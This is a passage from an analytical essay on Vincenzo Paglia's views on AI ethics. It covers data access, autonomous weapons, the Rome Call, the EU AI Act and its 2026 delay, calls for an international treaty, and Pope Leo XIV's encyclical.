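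The last part is exaggerated, and oil is not a very good comparison. Burning a barrel of oil uses it up, but any number of people can use the same data. If most people cannot, someone is keeping them out. This helps Paglia's argument, because he did not think redistributing wealth would be enough. He also wanted people to gain knowledge, legal rights and a part in decisions.

In his 2021 article, Paglia asks whether everyone will have a simple way to use big data, as even elderly people can now use the internet, or whether large companies, security services and political authorities will keep it for themselves. Chatbots have since given ordinary people an easy way to question systems built on huge amounts of data, which is part of what he was asking for, but they have not given people any control over the data. In June 2024 he told Rociola (2024) that the information people unknowingly hand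 to technology companies had become unimaginable wealth for its owners.

Paglia says less about discrimination. In the 2021 article he asks whether patients who enter a diagnostic or treatment protocol can count on impartial criteria, or whether biased algorithms will discriminate against them. He does not explain how this would happen, but an algorithm can discriminate even if its programmer is not prejudiced. For example, a hospital might use past spending to predict which patients need extra help. People who got too little care in the past would then look healthier than they are, and the program would pass them over again. The Swedish trial compared two ways of reading scans, and its overall figures cannot show whether every group of women benefited equally.

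He was most hopeful on the subject of hunger. On 24 September 2020 he joined Microsoft, IBM and the FAO for an online conference about AI and food. He told Vatican News (2020) that the world could now feed more than 9 billion people, yet more than 500 million were going hungry. That July, the FAO and other UN agencies had put the number higher, at almost 690 million. The conference was to present two projects for monitoring water use. He considered water just as important as food because many scholars expect future wars to be fought over it.

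But if there is already enough food for everyone, better monitoring is of limited help, because it can show where a harvest is failing or a river is running dry but cannot make anyone share the water or pay for the grain. Paglia partly acknowledged this when he said that resources must serve the common good and not the domination of land and people. In February 2025 he told Allaire (2025) that a technological imbalance could create conflicts perhaps worse than nuclear ones, but he gave no argument for the comparison.

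### Jobs

Paglia has said little about work, though he often compares AI with the industrial revolution. When Conti asked in 2019 whether robots might wipe out whole areas of employment, he replied that the danger was "concrete" and needed an ethical response. In August 2023 he told Reyes Alcaide (2023) that the Church was worried about AI's impact on the world of work. Neither remark covers which jobs are at risk or what should happen to the people who lose them. He is more hopeful in his 2021 article, where he notes that slavery, at least in its classical form, gradually ended as machines replaced human muscle.

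Paolo Benanti made the more specific prediction at the February 2020 press conference, where he sat beside Paglia. He said that earlier industrial revolutions had mostly affected blue-collar workers, while this one would mainly affect white-collar workers and "may lead to the end of the middle class".

*L'impatto dell'IA generativa sul mercato del lavoro* (2025), a review of individual studies and three meta-analyses, found mixed and inconclusive results on employment. The studies differ in their methods, the countries and industries they cover, and their definitions of AI.

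That neither confirms nor refutes Benanti's prediction. Paglia's remark is hard to test because it is so general that almost any loss of jobs would support it.

Paglia wrote in 2021 that work is one of the things people live by. If he is right, a government could replace every lost salary and still leave people worse off, and counting jobs and wages would miss that loss.

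## AI in war and the call for binding rules

Paglia's strongest warnings about AI concern war and human survival. When he and colleagues presented the Rome Call to reporters on 25 February 2020, he said that for the first time in history people could destroy themselves, "first by nuclear explosion, then the ecological one", and now through technology, in an "explosion of intelligence".

Paglia's phrase resembles "intelligence explosion", which AI researchers use for a machine that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people, but he does not seem to have meant that. He went straight on to physics, genetics and neuroscience, which together with fast computers let people intervene deeply in the human being. He told OFCS.Report at about the same time that this "third wave" brings a risk of self-dehumanisation as well as destruction. He therefore fears both that people will kill one another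 with the new tools and that they will survive but turn themselves into something else. Only the first fear is about war, since the second belongs with his case against transhumanism.

He repeated the warning at a later assembly of the Academy, saying that the human species now risks causing its own extinction, according to Vida e Família's *Pontificia Academia para a Vida discute novas tecnologias*. But he does not explain how AI would cause this. The weapons he lists could kill a great many people, but that is still far from extinction.

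He also told OFCS.Report that conflicts fought with these tools are "much more dangerous and easier" than nuclear ones. "Easier" is plausible, because a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while drones and software are cheap and widely available. He did not explain why they would be more dangerous.

### Drones, robots and civilians

In a January 2024 article in *Avvenire*, Paglia writes that AI is developing faster in the military than in education, health or any other part of life, and that it lets armed forces act without direct human involvement. He once asked a soldier why robots had not fully taken over the fighting, and the soldier answered that robots cost too much compared with men. This is one man's opinion, but if he was right, robots will take over as they get cheaper unless people decide to prevent it.

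Paglia's example of the new warfare is the use of drone swarms in Ukraine. He says that armies test such weapons in war rather than on the firing range, and wonders whether the testing helps to keep the war going. He offers no evidence that it does, and both sides have reasons to fight that are unrelated to testing. It is more plausible that a long war gives manufacturers information they could not get elsewhere, and so gives some of them an interest in its continuing.

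The same article says AI could support peace by predicting conflicts early enough for others to step in, giving diplomats better information and helping people understand one another across languages. Paglia names ChatGPT-4 as a tool for settling disputes, because it can follow the context of a conversation and reduce misunderstandings. He does not mention that a government planning an attack could also use such predictions to find where its neighbours are weak or divided.

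In June 2024, the day before Pope Francis addressed the G7 leaders, Paglia told Rociola that he expected the Pope to speak mainly about peace. He said that drones, cyberattacks and autonomous machines could have enormous consequences for civilians. Francis was more specific in the speech itself, *Discorso Papa G7*, where he asked governments to rethink "lethal autonomous weapons" and ban their use. These weapons can select and attack a target without a person making that choice.

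### Hiroshima

On 9 and 10 July 2024, the Academy brought religious leaders to Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call. Its partners for the event were Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interfaith relations. *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (McLellan, 2024) reports that representatives of eleven world religions took part, including Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís. The second day's programme began with testimony from an atomic bomb survivor, followed by wreath-laying at the Memorial Park and then the signing.

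In his opening greeting, published in the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), Paglia said that people can and must guide AI towards the good from the moment of its design, and asked that technology be "a driver of peace and reconciliation among peoples". He did not mention weapons, but Francis, in a written message to the conference, asked the participants to push for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to McLellan, Francis wrote that a machine should never choose to kill a person.

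Everyone in the hall could agree with Paglia, including the speakers from Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, but Francis was asking for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which governments would have to enforce and some do not want. None of the Rome Call's six principles mentions weapons, so signing it in Hiroshima did not mean accepting the ban. The addendum Benanti presented there was about generative AI.

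The signatories do not build weapons or command armies, so the Call's direct effect on war was probably small. They influence believers, who vote, work for technology companies and serve in armies. Governments would still have to write the rules, but Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, told the meeting that the Call embodies "the spirit needed for global AI governance".

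### An accord like Paris

Paglia's first argument for binding rules is the speed of AI development. He told Rociola that OpenAI had expected to take ten years to create ChatGPT but took three. People adapt more slowly, especially in ethics and law, so "we have to learn to run faster". In 2020, he had compared technology to a car already racing downhill, which people may no longer be able to brake unless they were in it from the start.

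Paglia wants all the world's governments to agree on ethical and legal rules for AI, as they did for nuclear energy and the climate. He called the 2024 G7 summit a starting point but said that a G7 without China is a problem, since China is also advanced in AI. In February 2025 he told Vatican News that he dreamed of an accord like the 2015 Paris climate agreement for emerging and converging technologies, above all AI, and he challenged the G20 and the United Nations to take responsibility for it.

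In his message for the World Day of Peace 2024, Francis had already urged the community of nations to adopt a binding treaty on the development and use of AI (Diocesi di San Miniato, 2023). Paglia wrote in *Avvenire* that the Pope was right and the matter was urgent. The Vatican has kept asking for international regulation. The Holy See Mission (2025) told the United Nations that common ethical principles should guide new bodies such as the Global Dialogue on AI, and it cited the Rome Call.

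A treaty would leave the decisions to governments, and Paglia wants neither governments nor companies to have sole control. He adds in his 2021 article that society should not simply rely on the moral sensitivity of engineers either. He proposes the same intermediate bodies that he wanted in health care, which would speak for users. He told OFCS.Report that such bodies also stop a society of isolated individuals from looking for a "Saviour".

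This would suit hospitals or schools, but it is harder to apply to war. The users of a military drone are soldiers, but the people who most need a say are the civilians below, who usually live in another country. Paglia does not explain who would represent them.

### What Europe has done

In the February 2025 interview with Allaire, during an AI summit in Paris, Paglia said the world needs shared rules. He said Europe had already taken this step, but without directly involving politics or the large technology companies, and that rules written without them have little meaning or value.

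He did not name the EU AI Act, the binding law the European Union adopted in 2024, and does not seem to have commented on it by name elsewhere. It is still the most likely target. His words may also have been mistranslated. The Spanish text in Periódico Avenida and the Portuguese one agree, but the Portuguese one credits a Spanish-language site, so their agreement is little evidence against a mistranslation.

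Taken literally, the remark is wrong about politics. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Two years later its supporters asked Parliament for a mandate to negotiate, and one of them said that many who once warned against rules now accepted them (European Parliament, 2023). Parliament and the national governments then reached a political agreement. According to ANSA's *European Parliament approves world's first AI law* (2024), the member states' ambassadors overcame the last resistance in February 2024, and Parliament gave its final approval in March by a huge majority.

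Companies had no vote, but they were involved in the process, as were the Catholic bishops. Zangrandi (2026), in *Leone XIV and Ursula, a Shared “Magnifica” Problem*, reports that COMECE, which represents the EU's bishops' conferences, submitted written positions and that some of its points reached the final text. Most of the large AI companies, though not Meta, later signed the voluntary code that goes with the Act.

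Paglia may have used "politics" more broadly to mean the governments of the countries where the most powerful companies are based. In the same interview he quoted the saying that the United States creates, China copies and Europe makes the rules, and he wanted Europe to create as well. If so, he has a point, since Europe cannot write rules for laboratories in California or Shenzhen that never sell to Europeans.

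Most of the large companies do want to sell to Europeans, though, and a law can evidently have value for companies that did not write it. In a footnote to his own 2021 article, Paglia cites a book in which Microsoft's Brad Smith praises the EU's 2016 data protection law, partly because it led companies to change their technology.

Other Catholics were much more positive about the Act. According to AgenSIR, Anton Jamnik, who chairs COMECE's ethics commission, called it the first robust European framework that does justice to the Union's ethical foundations. Benanti (2024) compared it to the highway code in *Intelligenza artificiale. L'AI Act dell'Unione Europea è una cintura di sicurezza*. He wrote that guardrails, driving licences and number plates did not destroy the car market but made people freer to go where they wanted with less danger. He explained that the law puts heavier controls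 on riskier uses and forbids some, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces.

Events in 2026 further supported Paglia's scepticism. On 7 May, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to move the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Parliament approved the delay in June, according to *EU tells EWTN News that Pope Leo's AI vision mirrors Europe's own rules* (Camara, 2026). The delay covers systems used in health care, education, employment and law enforcement, some of the uses that worry Paglia most. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, regretted the delay but said that companies needed clear obligations and the technical standards were not ready. He stressed that human oversight and the other protections remain in the law. The law also keeps its bans, and the negotiators added one on apps that make fake nude images of people without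 their consent.

Zangrandi attributes the changes to pressure from industry. If he is right, companies helped shape the rules, and people have to wait longer for protection as a result. This counts against Paglia's idea that rules gain value when companies take part. Spillmann had expected a confrontation in August 2026 over whether the Act would class the data company Palantir as high-risk, but the delay allows that question to be put off.

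Europe's law is no help at all with Paglia's greatest fear, because it excludes military and national security uses.

### Pledges, treaties and rivals

The Rome Call has no penalties, which critics noticed at once. In Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020), Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, says that technology companies need binding, detailed policies that hold them to account. "Specificity is critical if we are going to tackle the harms," she says. The article also quotes the journalist Karen Hao on "ethics-washing", superficial promises in place of real action. The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) adds that the Call's values were already common in corporate programmes, including Microsoft's. If so, Microsoft could benefit from the Vatican's reputation by signing,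 without changing anything it did.

Paglia had anticipated this, telling reporters before the signing that the Academy was not sponsoring anything or entering an exclusive partnership. It would work "without naivety", up to a point, with companies that were serious about the good of humanity and willing to bear the costs. Beyond that, he relied on his trust in Smith.

Trust is a reason to begin working with a company, but it does not let others check whether the company has kept its word. AI Now's recommendations would help more with that, since they include opening companies' technology to outside researchers and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. Paglia could have asked signatories for both measures without waiting for a government.

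Paglia's better defence is that he never offered the Call as a replacement for law. It encourages new regulation, and he later supported a treaty. Critics like those The Next Web describes fear that voluntary codes help companies avoid being regulated, but the Call did not stop the EU from passing its AI law four years later. The charge that the Call achieved little by itself is harder to answer.

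The Paris agreement has a similar weakness. Member countries must set emissions targets and report on them, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Countries can also leave. On 20 January 2025, three weeks before Paglia spoke of his dream, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw. Paglia knew that the agreement had not solved the problem, and had said in 2020 that awareness was still very weak after Paris.

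Almost every government joined the Paris climate agreement, including those of the United States and China, and regular reports let the public see which countries are falling behind. A similar accord on AI could make governments disclose how they use it in policing or welfare, but it would probably do much less about weapons. An army that gives up autonomous weapons alone may just become weaker, whereas a country that cuts its emissions alone still does some good.

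Paglia's other comparison, with nuclear technology, is more useful here because nuclear treaties brought inspectors as well as promises. But he made that history sound too easy when he told OFCS.Report that people "immediately" made agreements once they understood the danger. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not open for signature until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and several nuclear powers remain outside it. Nuclear inspectors can also count physical things such as uranium and centrifuges, whereas the software that steers a drone to its target can be copied in seconds and may look much like civilian software.

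None of this can work unless the rival powers consent. Paglia's best answer is that competitors have their own reasons to want rules. He told OFCS.Report that whoever leads such a revolution finds it hard to be alone and wants company, or at least a way to check on the others. He thought fear of destruction may have helped produce the moral concern, as it did with the climate. He also feared that people would not fully understand the danger until it had hurt them. It may well take such harm to bring about a treaty.

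### When a code is not enough

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026, goes further than Paglia in some respects. In a section on weapons and AI, Leo condemns the way war is coming to seem normal. Zangrandi quotes him as saying that ownership of data cannot be entrusted to private parties alone, whereas Paglia had mostly asked who would have access to it. Leo also objects to a few people deciding which values an AI system follows, because their private morality then becomes part of the system's "invisible infrastructure".

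The Commission welcomed all this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists the next day that Europe already had an effective legal framework for AI, according to Eunews (2026). "What the Pope describes is what Europe is already doing," he later told Camara. The same article also reports Parliament's vote for the delay. Regnier was right about protecting children and banning social scoring, but the Act contains nothing equivalent to the encyclical's demands on data ownership and weapons.

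Some in the Church now think the approach Paglia led is outdated. In Catholic News Service's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026), Bishop Antonio Staglianò, president of the Pontifical Academy of Theology, says that if the Church organised a code of ethics, profit-driven technology giants would "manipulate it, bypass it and exploit it as they please". He points out that the world has many beautiful charters of human rights and asks who has abided by them. Leo had told the academy in September 2025 that an "exclusively ethical approach" to AI was not enough, and that ethics needs an account of what a human being is.

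Staglianò and Whittaker see the same weakness in voluntary codes, but Whittaker wants detailed, enforceable rules, while Staglianò wants to change the human heart. Nobody can enforce such a change, and a company that would evade a code could ignore a moral appeal even more easily. Leo's point departs from Paglia less than it may seem to, because Paglia's 2021 article already tied the ethics of AI to an account of the human person.

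Giovanni Tridente is kinder in SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale*. He writes that the algor-ethics phase served its purpose by getting the Church into the debate early and giving it a vocabulary, but that the formulas no longer match reality. He also notes that Leo no longer leaves the subject to a single institution. A new commission brings together four Vatican departments and three academies, including Paglia's former one.

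In July 2026 Paglia discussed the encyclical on Radio Radicale, in a programme that also covered the need for common rules on civilian and military AI. In August he told Sky TG24 that a solid ethical dimension was indispensable.

Paglia and Leo both think technology has got ahead of ethics, but Paglia wants ethics and law to develop faster, while Leo asks for "the courage to slow the adoption of AI". A hospital or a school can follow Leo's advice by itself and wait until it understands what it is buying. An army is much less likely to wait if it believes its enemy won't, so in war even Leo's approach depends on the kind of agreement Paglia wants.
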